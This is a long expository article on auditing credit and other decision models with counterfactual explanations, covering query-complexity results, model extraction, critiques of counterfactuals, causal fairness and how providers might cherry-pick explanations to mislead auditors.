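A system with hand-written rules can also behave in ways its designers didn't intend. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) presents a tool that explains such systems' conclusions so that engineers can correct the rules. The tool can list the whole chain of rules behind a conclusion, give only the last rule applied, compare two cases with different outcomes, or provide a counterfactual.

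The demonstration uses a small loan system. Alex has a credit score of 680, a monthly income of $5,000 and monthly debt payments of $2,000, so the ratio of debt to income is 0.40. The system refuses anyone with a ratio above 0.349999. As a counterfactual, the tool finds the most similar approved applicant, who has a ratio of 0.20, debt payments of $1,000 and a credit score of 700. An engineer who read only this would greatly overestimate the change required. Cutting the payments to just under $1,750 would bring Alex below the limit, and the credit score was not the reason for the refusal. The listing of the rule chain gives the exact threshold, so here it is the better test of whether the code matches the policy. It would also show that a ratio of exactly 0.35 leads to refusal, which an engineer might otherwise miss. That is a fault if the policy limit is "up to 35%", but not if it is "under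 35%".

Counterfactuals are more useful for checking the policy itself. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that engineers compare similar applicants with different outcomes and ask whether the intended rule is too strict or too lenient for its purpose. They demonstrated their tool but did not test whether it helped engineers find more errors.

### How XAudit counts the questions

Neither study says how many questions an audit requires. Yadav and colleagues define the problem precisely enough to calculate this. Before the audit, the provider and the auditor agree on a type of explanation. The auditor also knows the family the model belongs to, such as linear models or decision trees, but not the particular model. The audit then proceeds in rounds:

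1. The auditor chooses any input and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider returns the model's decision and an explanation of it.
3. The auditor either answers "yes" or "no" to the question under audit, or starts another round.

The cost of the audit is the number of rounds. The results assume that the provider answers truthfully.

The question is whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as postcode. Yadav and colleagues call two inputs a responsive pair if they differ only in that feature and get different decisions. They then define the model's feature sensitivity as

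s(f) = the probability that a randomly drawn pair differing only in the feature is responsive.

If s(f) = 0, no pair is responsive. In the loan example, a pair consists of two applications with the same income and debt, one with a flagged postcode and one without. The pair is responsive if the penalty changes the decision at that income and debt.

An (ε, δ)-auditor is a procedure that meets two conditions for every model in the family. If s(f) is greater than ε, the auditor must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If s(f) is zero, the auditor must always answer "no". If s(f) is between zero and ε, the auditor may answer either way, because no fixed number of random tests can reliably detect an arbitrarily rare effect.

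The simplest such auditor draws random pairs and answers "yes" if any of them is responsive. If s(f) is greater than ε, the probability that n pairs all fail to respond is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To bring this down to δ, the auditor needs

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 100 × ln 20, or about 300 pairs and 600 decisions. This method works for any model and requires no explanations, so it is a fair baseline. However, the cost rises as the fault becomes rarer. If one pair in ten responds to the postcode penalty of 6, about 30 pairs are enough. With a penalty of 0.6, the band of affected scores would be a tenth as wide, and the auditor would need about 300.

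Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for a finite set of possible models. The auditor keeps a list of every model consistent with the answers so far and picks the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most models. The audit can stop once the remaining models all have the property in question or all lack it, even if they differ in other ways, so it can take fewer questions than learning the whole model. The second applicant in the opening example is a question of this kind, chosen because each of the three suspected models would give a different answer.

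### Why one counterfactual is enough for a linear model

Yadav and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, one nearest counterfactual is enough to determine whether a feature matters. A linear model approves an applicant when w · x + b ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights and w · x is the weighted sum of the features. Suppose an applicant falls short by c, so that w · x + b = −c. Changing the input by v raises the score by w · v, so the applicant reaches the boundary when w · v = c.

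The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w · v is at most ‖w‖ × ‖v‖, where ‖w‖ and ‖v‖ are the straight-line lengths of the two lists. The two sides are equal only when v points in the same direction as w. Any change that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least c / ‖w‖, and only one change is that short:

x′ − x = (c / ‖w‖²) w.

Every entry in this change is the feature's weight multiplied by the same positive number. If the entry for postcode is zero, postcode's weight is also zero and it can never affect a decision, so the auditor answers "no". If the entry is nonzero, so is the weight, and some pair must be responsive, so the auditor answers "yes". (For an approved applicant the direction is reversed, but the argument is the same.) The answer is always right, however small s(f) is. Unlike the tests in the table, this method also proves compliance, because the auditor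 knows the model is linear.

The deployed loan model has weights of 1 for income, −0.5 for debt and −6 for a flagged postcode. We can treat the postcode flag as a number, with 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged. The applicant falls short by 9, and ‖w‖² = 1 + 0.25 + 36 = 37.25. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes the input as follows.

| | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual instance | 34 | 14 | 1 |
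| Change under the deployed model | +0.24 | −0.12 | −1.45 |
| Counterfactual for the deployed model | 34.24 | 13.88 | −0.45 |
| Change under the intended rule | +2.4 | −1.2 | 0 |

The postcode entry of −1.45 immediately shows the postcode penalty. A smaller penalty would be just as easy to detect this way. With a penalty of 0.6, the entry would still be −1.34, but random testing would then need about 300 pairs.

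An auditor can also calculate the size of the penalty from the counterfactual. Dividing the three changes by the change in income gives the model's weights, which are 1, −0.5 and −6. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so putting its values into the weighted sum gives the threshold, 30. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) that one counterfactual is enough to determine a linear model's whole boundary under any suitably smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. The result also covers logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum into a probability, so it is relevant to banking, where they note that rules often restrict nonlinear models.

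### When the single question fails

The counterfactual in the table has a postcode of −0.45, which cannot occur. The proof assumes that every feature can take any value, but a real system would allow only 0 or 1 for the postcode. Under this restriction, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance has an income of 36.4, a debt of 12.8 and an unflagged postcode. It still exposes the penalty, because a change of postcode counts as no larger than a change of 1 in income. If it counted as more than about 7.6, the nearest counterfactual would keep the flagged postcode and have an income of 41.2 and a debt of 10.4. An auditor who applied the one-question test would then wrongly conclude that postcode does not matter. When all values are possible, rescaling the features changes the size of the postcode entry but can never make it zero.

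The threshold test would still catch the fault in this case. Under the intended rule, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 36.4 and a debt of 12.8 with no change of postcode, but the model refuses that application. Running several tests on the same counterfactual therefore makes sense.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes, which gives a distance that is not smooth in the required sense. Otto and colleagues show that a linear model then always has a nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature, the one that raises the score most per unit of distance. If that feature is income, the counterfactual doesn't show how the model uses postcode. For this distance, they give a procedure that recovers the whole boundary from one more counterfactual than there are features, unless the first question is unlucky, so the loan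 model would need four. That is still very few, but the procedure also assumes that features can take any value.

Real searches often return a counterfactual that is only close to the nearest one. Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, calculate the effect for linear models. If the true counterfactual is at distance r and the reported one misses it by e, the direction of the change is wrong by at most arctan(e/r). If e is 10% of r, that is less than 6 degrees. A feature with no weight could then make up as much as a tenth of the length of the reported change, so the auditor has to set a tolerance to avoid the false alarms that would come from treating any nonzero entry as a violation. In the loan example, postcode makes up 98% of the length, far more than an error of this size could cause.

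They also describe how to reduce the error by asking for a counterfactual of the counterfactual, then repeating. If the error is at most the square of the distance to the boundary, then starting from a distance of 0.5, the successive answers lie within 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.004 of the boundary, and the direction becomes more accurate each time. This works only if the error shrinks faster than the distance. A search that moves in fixed-size steps may not improve this way.

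Other explanations do not give the same guarantee. Yadav and colleagues compare counterfactuals with anchors, which describe a box around an input in which the model nearly always gives the same decision. A truthful anchor can be entirely on the side of the input away from the boundary, in which case the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the decision itself. In the worst case, then, anchors do not reduce the number of questions an auditor must ask. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many questions on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year.

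### Decision trees need more questions

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues replace counterfactuals with decision paths. A path lists the conditions that an input met in the tree, such as "income over 30, debt under 10". If the feature under audit appears in the path, the auditor answers "yes" and stops. Otherwise, the auditor changes the input so that it fails one of the listed conditions, and asks for the new path. In the worst case the auditor explores the whole tree, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the tree's size.

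They trained trees on three public datasets and ran each audit 1,000 times. The audited feature was sex or gender in Adult and in Credit, a dataset on credit-card default, and type of wilderness area in Covertype, a dataset on forests.

| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Average questions with paths | Average questions with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
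| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

Paths cut the number of questions by a factor of about 4 to 23 in these rows. The reduction was smallest on Covertype, where random testing found the feature quickly.

However, random testing stops when it finds a pair with different decisions, whereas the path method stops when it finds that the tree tests the feature. A tree can test sex and then reach the same decision on both branches, for instance when the split only makes one group's prediction more certain. The path method would flag such a tree even if sex never changed a decision. To prove a violation, the auditor would still have to find a pair with different decisions, and the table does not include the work that step takes.

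These results support using explanations in audits, but they are not evidence about counterfactuals. The one-question theorem does not extend to trees either. For any model, a nearest counterfactual that changes sex proves that sex matters. But if the counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, a tree may still use sex elsewhere, because a counterfactual describes only the boundary near one applicant.

### Extensions to other nonlinear models

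Later work studies how many counterfactuals it takes to identify a nonlinear model completely. Most audits don't require complete identification, but as Yadav and colleagues point out, anyone who has identified the model exactly can answer any question about its decisions. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for several families of models, assuming that the questioner knows how the counterfactuals are chosen. This assumption matters because the questioner learns partly by ruling out every model that would have had a closer counterfactual.

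Some nonlinear models are very easy to audit with counterfactuals. Suppose a model approves people only if every feature lies within its own range, such as an income between 30 and 80 and an age between 21 and 65. Two counterfactuals identify all the limits, however many features there are. The questioner asks about one input with every feature at its minimum and another with every feature at its maximum. The answers are the two opposite corners of the approved region. If a benefit requires an unknown subset of 20 conditions, one counterfactual is enough, because the nearest counterfactual for a claimant who meets none of the conditions adds exactly the required ones. With decisions alone, the questioner would need 20 questions.

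Parity rules are at the other extreme. Their outcome depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even, so changing any one of those features switches the outcome. The provider can truthfully return the same feature every time, which reveals nothing about the others. Counterfactuals then save at most one question. Few policies work like this, but ordered rules with exceptions are common and can be even harder to audit.

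Some policies apply rules in order, such as "approve all existing customers; otherwise refuse anyone with a default; otherwise approve only those who meet the remaining conditions". Mansouri and colleagues prove that identifying a model of this kind with m yes-or-no features can take at least 2^(m−2) − 1 questions, which is 262,143 for 20 features. It can take this many because the nearest counterfactual nearly always comes from changing customer status or default history, so it rarely reveals the remaining conditions.

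An auditor who can restrict the search can avoid much of this. If the auditor fixes customer status at "new" and default history at "none", only the remaining conditions can change the decision. When the rule is simply that an applicant must meet all of these conditions, another of Mansouri and colleagues' results implies that two counterfactuals are enough to identify them. The auditor has to know which features to fix, but a series of counterfactuals that keep changing the same two features would strongly suggest which ones. The option to hold features fixed can therefore matter more to an audit's efficiency than the number of questions allowed.

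Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use restricted searches to reconstruct decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the centre of a region, starting with the whole input space, and ask for the nearest counterfactual within that region.
2. If there is one, split the region at the value where each changed feature crosses the boundary, and add the new regions to a list.
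3. If there is none, record that the model makes the same decision throughout the region.
4. Repeat until no regions are left on the list.

The result makes the same decision as the original model on every possible input. An auditor could use it to check any rule in the first table and prove compliance as well as violations.

Khouna and colleagues tested the algorithm on public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The earlier exact method for single trees requires the provider to say which leaf each input reaches. The new algorithm doesn't need this information, and it still used orders of magnitude fewer queries. On random forests, which they tested only on COMPAS, the number of queries grew more slowly than the total size of the forest. Large forests often contain redundant trees, so a smaller tree can reproduce their decisions.

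The worst case is much less favourable. If every feature has 10 thresholds, the formula gives a maximum of 2,661 queries for three features and about 52 billion for ten. The provider also has to run an exact solver and let the auditor choose the region for every search, which is much more than a typical explanation service offers.

Providers have a reason to refuse this, because a competitor could use the same counterfactuals to reconstruct a model and steal it. Khouna and colleagues and Otto and colleagues describe their methods as attacks for this reason. Sokol and Flach had already warned that counterfactuals from a decision tree reveal its exact thresholds. One of their FICO explanations combined four conditions and revealed a large part of the tree. Yadav and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might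 resolve the conflict between auditing a model and protecting it, but they leave the details to future work.

If the provider gives the auditor the whole model, the auditor does not need to limit queries and can measure how widespread a violation is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that combine many trees. Earlier solvers looked for a single pair of inputs that differed only in the protected features and got clearly different outputs. One such pair proves a violation but does not show how common violations are. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant output. The paper's tool, XCount, estimates how many of these regions have a partner that differs only in the protected features and whose output differs by more than a chosen margin. The estimate has a guaranteed error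 bound at a chosen confidence level.

In tests on 3,194 problems from 10 datasets, with 10 to 100 trees per model, XCount was about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools. The count also fell when the models were trained with regularisation, which penalises complexity, so developers could use the count to check whether a change in training reduces the problem. But the count doesn't measure how many people are affected, because a region with thousands of applicants counts the same as an empty one. An auditor who wants that figure still has to weight each region by its number of applicants.

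## The case that counterfactuals show too little of a model's rule

XCount can estimate how widespread a violation is because it works on the whole model. An auditor with only counterfactuals knows how the model behaves near a few applicants, and critics argue that this is too little to judge a rule. The counterfactuals may leave out the feature that matters or describe applicants who could never exist. They also describe changes to the model's inputs, even when the auditor is concerned with causes in the world.

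### What one point on the boundary proves

A single counterfactual can prove that a model violates a rule, but even the true nearest counterfactual can prove compliance only within its distance from the input, which may be tiny. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and an exact solver proves that changing each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction cannot switch the decision. The proof covers a cube with sides of 0.2, which is 0.8% of the input space with three features and about one ten-millionth with ten.

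A set of counterfactuals can therefore show no violation even when the model breaks its intended rule. Suppose an auditor picks 20 applicants at random, one applicant in ten has a flagged postcode, and the search for counterfactuals is allowed to change only income. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 has a flagged postcode, in which case every counterfactual will match the intended rule.

A counterfactual shows only the nearest change that would alter the model's decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a credit model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. Someone with one year of employment would learn that two years are enough, but not that five are too many. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021)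 warns that people extend counterfactuals to cases these explanations do not cover and become overconfident.

Random sampling partly answers this objection. If the counterfactuals for 59 randomly drawn applicants all match the intended rule, that is good evidence that the fault affects fewer than one applicant in twenty, by the same calculation as for XAudit's random pairs. This works only if the auditor chooses the applicants, and the result does not cover inputs that are rare in the population.

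White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, base their objection on the philosopher of science James Woodward's view that an explanation must include a generalisation linking changes in the inputs to changes in the outcome. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan at a salary of $32,000 but would have approved him at $35,000. This counterfactual does not show how much each feature contributed to his score or whether features interact, for example if years of employment matter only for people earning less than $34,000.

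Their own method, CLEAR, uses counterfactuals to build the missing generalisation. For each feature, it finds the smallest change to that feature alone that switches the decision. It then fits a regression equation to about 200 artificial cases around the applicant, drawn about equally from both sides of the boundary, uses the equation to predict those changes, and reports how far off the predictions are. Across five case studies, these equations were on average over 40% more faithful to the model than those from LIME, a popular method that also fits a local equation but does not measure its own error. An auditor could read the weight of debt from such an equation and compare it with the rule's 0.5, although the equation describes the model only in the neighbourhood of that applicant.

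### Rules in place of counterfactuals

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, argue that high-stakes decisions need rule-based explanations instead of counterfactual ones. In their example, a bank tells a customer that she would have got a loan if she had raised her income from 500 to 700 and cut her open accounts from four to three. Another customer with an income of 500 and four accounts gets a loan, because the two customers differ in some other feature. The counterfactual is true, but the first customer will probably feel that the bank treated her unfairly.

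A rule-based explanation would instead state, for example, that the bank refuses everyone with an income of 500 or less and an employment history of ten years or less. Geng and colleagues call such a rule globally consistent if it has no exceptions anywhere in the input space. Such a rule gives the customer no advice, but it covers a whole region of inputs, which is what an auditor of a general policy wants.

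It is also much harder to verify. To establish a counterfactual, a search needs to find one input with the other decision. To establish a rule, it has to exclude every such input among those that meet the rule's conditions. Geng and colleagues do this with a counterfactual search:

1. Propose a rule that the refused customer meets.
2. Keep the rule's conditions in force and search for a counterfactual by changing anything else.
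3. If the search finds one, the rule has an exception. Add a condition that excludes it, and search again.
4. If the search finds none, accept the rule.

For example, a bank might refuse a customer aged 50 with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The first candidate rule is that the bank refuses everyone aged 50 or under with at least four accounts. The search finds two customers who fit this rule but are accepted, one with an income of 900 and five accounts, and one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding the condition "income of 500 or less" excludes both. If another search finds no exceptions, the revised rule stands.

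The method works because every counterfactual must break at least one condition of every globally consistent rule. Otherwise, it would be an exception to that rule. Geng and colleagues call this relationship duality, and it means that rules and counterfactuals are less opposed than the objection suggests.

Their experiments show how much the search for exceptions matters. On the Adult dataset, 97.4% of the rules from an earlier system that checked only stored cases had exceptions elsewhere, as did about 87% of anchors, which rely on random samples. Both new counterfactual-based algorithms found rules without known exceptions on Adult and on a credit dataset. On two datasets with neural networks, between 1% and 23% of their rules still failed because the search tool sometimes missed an exception. The same tool also checked the final rules, so the true failure rates could be higher.

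A rule can also hide a fault. Two equally short rules cover our loan applicant, who has an income of 34, a debt of 14 and a flagged postcode:

- The model refuses everyone with an income of 34 or less and a debt of 14 or more.
- The model refuses everyone with an income of 34 or less and a flagged postcode.

Both are globally consistent for the deployed model, and neither holds if a condition is removed. The first also holds under the intended rule, so an auditor learns nothing from it. The second exposes the penalty, because the intended rule would approve someone with an income of 34 and no debt. Neither shows that the model's income threshold for this applicant is 43, because Geng and colleagues' method takes its limits from the applicant's own values, so an auditor still needs the counterfactual to check a threshold.

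### Several true explanations for one decision

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe three ways counterfactual explanations are incomplete. A counterfactual does not list the features that have to stay the same. It does not cover other people who get the same decision. Even for one person, it may be only one of several minimal changes that would switch the decision, in which case the decision is overdetermined.

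A counterfactual explanation can hide bias when more than one change would have reversed the decision. In one example, a bank refuses a woman with an income of €50,000 and truthfully tells her that €100,000 would have been enough. But the bank would also have approved a man with her existing income. Anyone who sees only the statement about income will miss the sex bias.

Listing every minimal change is an obvious remedy, but the list can be very long. If a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no features and changing any three would switch it, there are 1,140 minimal changes. Asher and colleagues therefore propose a shorter set that must cover every potentially prejudicial feature. In the bank example, the explanation would have to show that the woman's income would have been enough for a man.

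An auditor with query access can make this check without the bank's help by setting the protected feature to each of its other values and repeating the search each time. For our applicant, removing the postcode flag lowers the income needed from 43 to 37. The check covers only the features the auditor thinks to test, and detecting a bias that affects only older women, for example, requires testing sex and age together.

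Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much the choice of method affects the explanation a reader sees. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 decisions per model using ten counterfactual methods, anchors, and SHAP, which scores every feature's contribution to a prediction. This produced 192,000 explanations.

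One case from the Adult dataset is typical of the problem. The model predicted that a woman earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual. Two changed her sex and four changed her race, while DiCE changed only her age and capital gains. A reader who saw only DiCE's answer would have no reason to suspect that sex or race affected the prediction.

Two measures summarise the results for all the datasets:

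| Measure, averaged over the 40 datasets | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Features that at least one counterfactual method left out | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Features that at least one counterfactual method changed | 62.1% | 63.3% |

The 99.6% figure means that someone who could choose among the methods could keep almost any feature out of an explanation. The next section covers providers who do this deliberately. But the figure is less worrying than it sounds, because short explanations leave out most features anyway. The sparsest method changed only about 15% of features, so it alone left out about 85%. Some disagreement is also expected, because six of the methods look for plausible counterfactuals and four look only for close ones.

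The second row is more useful to an auditor. Together, the four methods that search only for close counterfactuals changed about 36% of features, and running all ten methods changed many more. But in the average case, even all ten left more than a third of features out of their explanations, and Brughmans and colleagues did not measure whether the models depended on those features. A change that appears in only one explanation may also be unnecessary, so the auditor should restore that feature's original value and query the model again, as with DiCE's results.

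Disagreement among methods is therefore a reason to use several and test their results. Wachter and colleagues suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one alone.

### Adversarial and unjustified counterfactuals

The search that produces counterfactuals can also produce adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. For instance, a few stray dots around a handwritten 0 can make a classifier label it a 5. If a counterfactual is an adversarial example, it may reveal little about how the model treats ordinary cases.

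In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) counts an input as an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A perfect digit classifier would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since some altered image of a 3 really is a 9. He also notes that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example does not.

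In an audit, the intended rule can supply the correct answer. The counterfactual income of 43 is not an adversarial example, because the rule would approve that application too. It still exposes a fault, because the model wrongly refuses applications with incomes between 37 and 43. When a model approves a bankrupt applicant at an income of 137, the counterfactual itself violates the rule, which requires refusal. Freiesleben gives a similar case in which an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. If the rule does not mention pets, this is a fault that applicants can easily exploit.

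Adversarial examples are most common with images, where the training data cover a tiny part of the input space and the model has to extrapolate elsewhere. Models of loan applications can have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the other decision even though the region contains no correctly classified training case.

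They looked for such pockets by sampling random points around each test case, up to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training case in the other class. They linked neighbouring points with the same decision, then widened the search to see whether each cluster reached a training case. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal defendants, where on average about 27% of the nearby points with the other decision were unjustified.

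These figures measure the risk that a search will end in a pocket. To test how often that happens, Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where at least a quarter of those nearby points were unjustified. For the data on defendants, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were still justified. The lowest share was 63%, on a small dataset about irises. The risk also depends on the type of model. On the same housing data, 63% of cases had a pocket nearby with a random forest but only 29% with a support vector machine. Logistic regression cannot have such pockets, because its boundary divides the input space into two connected parts.

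An auditor should keep unjustified counterfactuals, even though they make poor advice. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) links them to overfitting and excessive generalisation, which a developer would want to know about.

Such a point proves a violation if the intended rule gives a clear answer for that input and the model gives a different one, however unusual the input is. The violation is more serious if someone could submit the input, as with the false claim about pets. If the rule does not cover the input, as with an applicant aged 20 who has 25 years of employment, the point shows only how the model extrapolates. The lender may still want to reject such applications before they reach the model.

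A justified counterfactual can also reveal a fault. If the model learned the postcode penalty from past decisions, real approvals at high incomes connect directly to the counterfactual income of 43. Justification may therefore help a developer decide what to fix. A fault in a well-supported region suggests a problem with the training data or labels, while a fault in an isolated region suggests that the model needs more data there or a simpler form.

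### Changing a field and changing its cause

In his dissertation, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it represents. Editing the postcode field and running the model again shows how the model uses postcode, but not what would happen if the applicant moved house, or whether the applicant would have been refused if they had been of another race. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ask whether people confuse the two kinds of explanation.

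Kusner and colleagues turned the question about race into a formal test in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model passes if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every other value a′ of that attribute,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute, here race, had been a′ and every feature that depends on it had changed accordingly. To compute this, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations for how features influence one another. The auditor first uses the person's actual features to infer the characteristics that do not depend on race. The auditor then changes race in the equations, recalculates income, postcode and everything else that race affects, and enters the result into the decision model.

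The answer depends on the equations in the auditor's causal model. Suppose our applicant belongs to a minority group, and the auditor considers two models. In one, race affects only where people live. In the other, discrimination also lowers the group's incomes by 4.

| Question | Inputs that change | Deployed model | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the actual decision? | None | 21, refuse | 27, refuse |
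| What if only the postcode field changed? | Postcode unflagged | 27, refuse | 27, refuse |
| What if the person were of another race, and race affected only postcode? | Postcode unflagged | 27, refuse | 27, refuse |
| What if race affected postcode and income? | Postcode unflagged, income 38 | 31, approve | 31, approve |

In the last row, the decision switches under the intended rule too. A lender could remove the postcode penalty and follow its own rule perfectly, yet still fail counterfactual fairness because the rule uses income. If the rule's purpose includes not passing on discrimination in pay, the rule would be misspecified. The verdict also depends on the assumed effect of discrimination on income. If discrimination lowered incomes by 2 instead of 4, the score in the last row would be 29 and the decision would not switch.

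Kasirzadeh and Smart raised a more basic difficulty in 2021, arguing that social categories such as race and gender often cannot be changed in a counterfactual while everything else about the person stays the same. If a person's race consists partly of their family history and how others treat them, it is unclear who the same applicant of another race would be. Anyone who writes the causal equations has to take a position on this. Editing the race field in the model's input avoids the difficulty because it tests only whether the output changes when that field does.

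Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail if it ignores how changing one feature affects others. Barocas and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who raises their income by taking a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a pay rise instead, both features improve, so a smaller rise may be enough. In 2021, Karimi and colleagues proposed searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model to calculate side effects, instead of searching for the nearest input that changes the decision. An auditor needs this kind of analysis to check whether the lender's advice works, but not to check an income threshold.

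Questions about proxies fall between these two kinds. Asher and colleagues allow for a prejudicial factor that is not an input to the model but can be worked out exactly from a combination of inputs. In practice the match is usually imperfect, as with postcode and race. Counterfactuals can show that a model uses postcode, but not that postcode stands in for race. To show that, the auditor needs data on both, though not necessarily a causal model.

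| Audit question | What the auditor needs besides access to the model | Causal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing the postcode field alone switch a decision? | Nothing | No |
| Does the model approve at the threshold in the policy? | The written rule | No |
| Does postcode predict race among applicants? | Data on both | No |
| Does the model add more to the income needed in one racial group than in another? | The written rule and a sample with race recorded | No |
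| How much of a gap in approval rates results from race? | Data on outcomes and assumptions about their causes | Yes |
| Would this person have been approved if they had been of another race? | Assumptions about what race affects and what would stay the same | Yes |
| Will an applicant who takes a better-paid job be approved? | Knowledge of how the move affects other features | Yes |

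## The case that the audited party controls what the auditor sees

An auditor doesn't need a causal model to check whether a model applies the intended threshold or uses a forbidden feature, but the answers must come from the model that makes the decisions. In many audits the provider runs that model, computes the counterfactuals and decides which ones to hand over. Critics conclude that an auditor cannot certify a model using explanations from an interested party, however good the method for finding counterfactuals is.

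Providers often have an obvious interest in giving explanations that nobody can contest. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, the applicant could use a more revealing explanation to prove discrimination in court, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *ExpProof*. The bank could lie, or it could mislead the auditor with true counterfactuals, either by choosing convenient ones or by training a model in which the usual search for counterfactuals finds nothing wrong.

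### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues give the example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the model would also have approved her original application if it had listed her as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have given her that explanation instead.

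Their definition of cherry-picking starts from everything the provider's procedure could have produced. For a factual instance x, the admissible set is

E(x) = {A_f(x) : f is one of the provider's models and A is one of its explanation methods},

where A_f(x) is the counterfactual that method A returns for model f. A random method counts as a different method for each seed, so every pair of f and A gives exactly one answer. A utility function u(x, e) scores each counterfactual e, for example by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties. This produces a ranking of the whole set. A reported counterfactual e is cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1, meaning that the procedure could have produced a better one by the provider's own ranking.

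The definition assumes that the provider chose a reasonable ranking before seeing the results. Another of their examples shows what can happen if it did not. A lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract, and the lender's procedure produces five valid counterfactuals.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance after rescaling | Rank by distance |
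|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| Income €30,000, permanent contract, age 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| Income €26,000, permanent contract, age 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent contract, age 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

A lender that ranks counterfactuals by fewest changes has to report one that changes gender. But if it looks at all five first and then says it ranks by distance, it can report the third row, which leaves gender out. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender withholds the ranking it really used. Distance is a standard criterion, so the claim would not look suspicious.

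The lender with the postcode penalty has the same option, because the scale it chooses for income determines whether postcode appears in the explanation. The fault is still detectable when postcode is left out, because the explanation gives an income threshold of 43 and the rule sets it at 37. This kind of selection therefore works better against an auditor who only looks for forbidden features than against one who also compares thresholds.

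### What an auditor can detect at each level of access

Hinns and colleagues first consider an auditor who has the full stated procedure, including the code, model, seeds and ranking. They trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and ran DiCE's random variant with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate counterfactuals per person. The imagined provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

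When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the first ten cases were enough to show that the claim was false, because some reported counterfactuals were further away than others in the set. When it claimed to rank by the number of features changed, every counterfactual reported in the first ten cases tied with the best one available, but checking 100 cases revealed 8 in which the provider had passed over a better candidate.

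Ten cases were too few. If 8% of cases show a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none, and the auditor needs 36 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. Ranking by the number of changed features also produces many ties, and each tie lets the provider choose freely, so an auditor should insist on a ranking that rarely produces ties.

Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the reported counterfactuals. The provider may have tried hundreds of seeds and disclosed only the ten that suited it.

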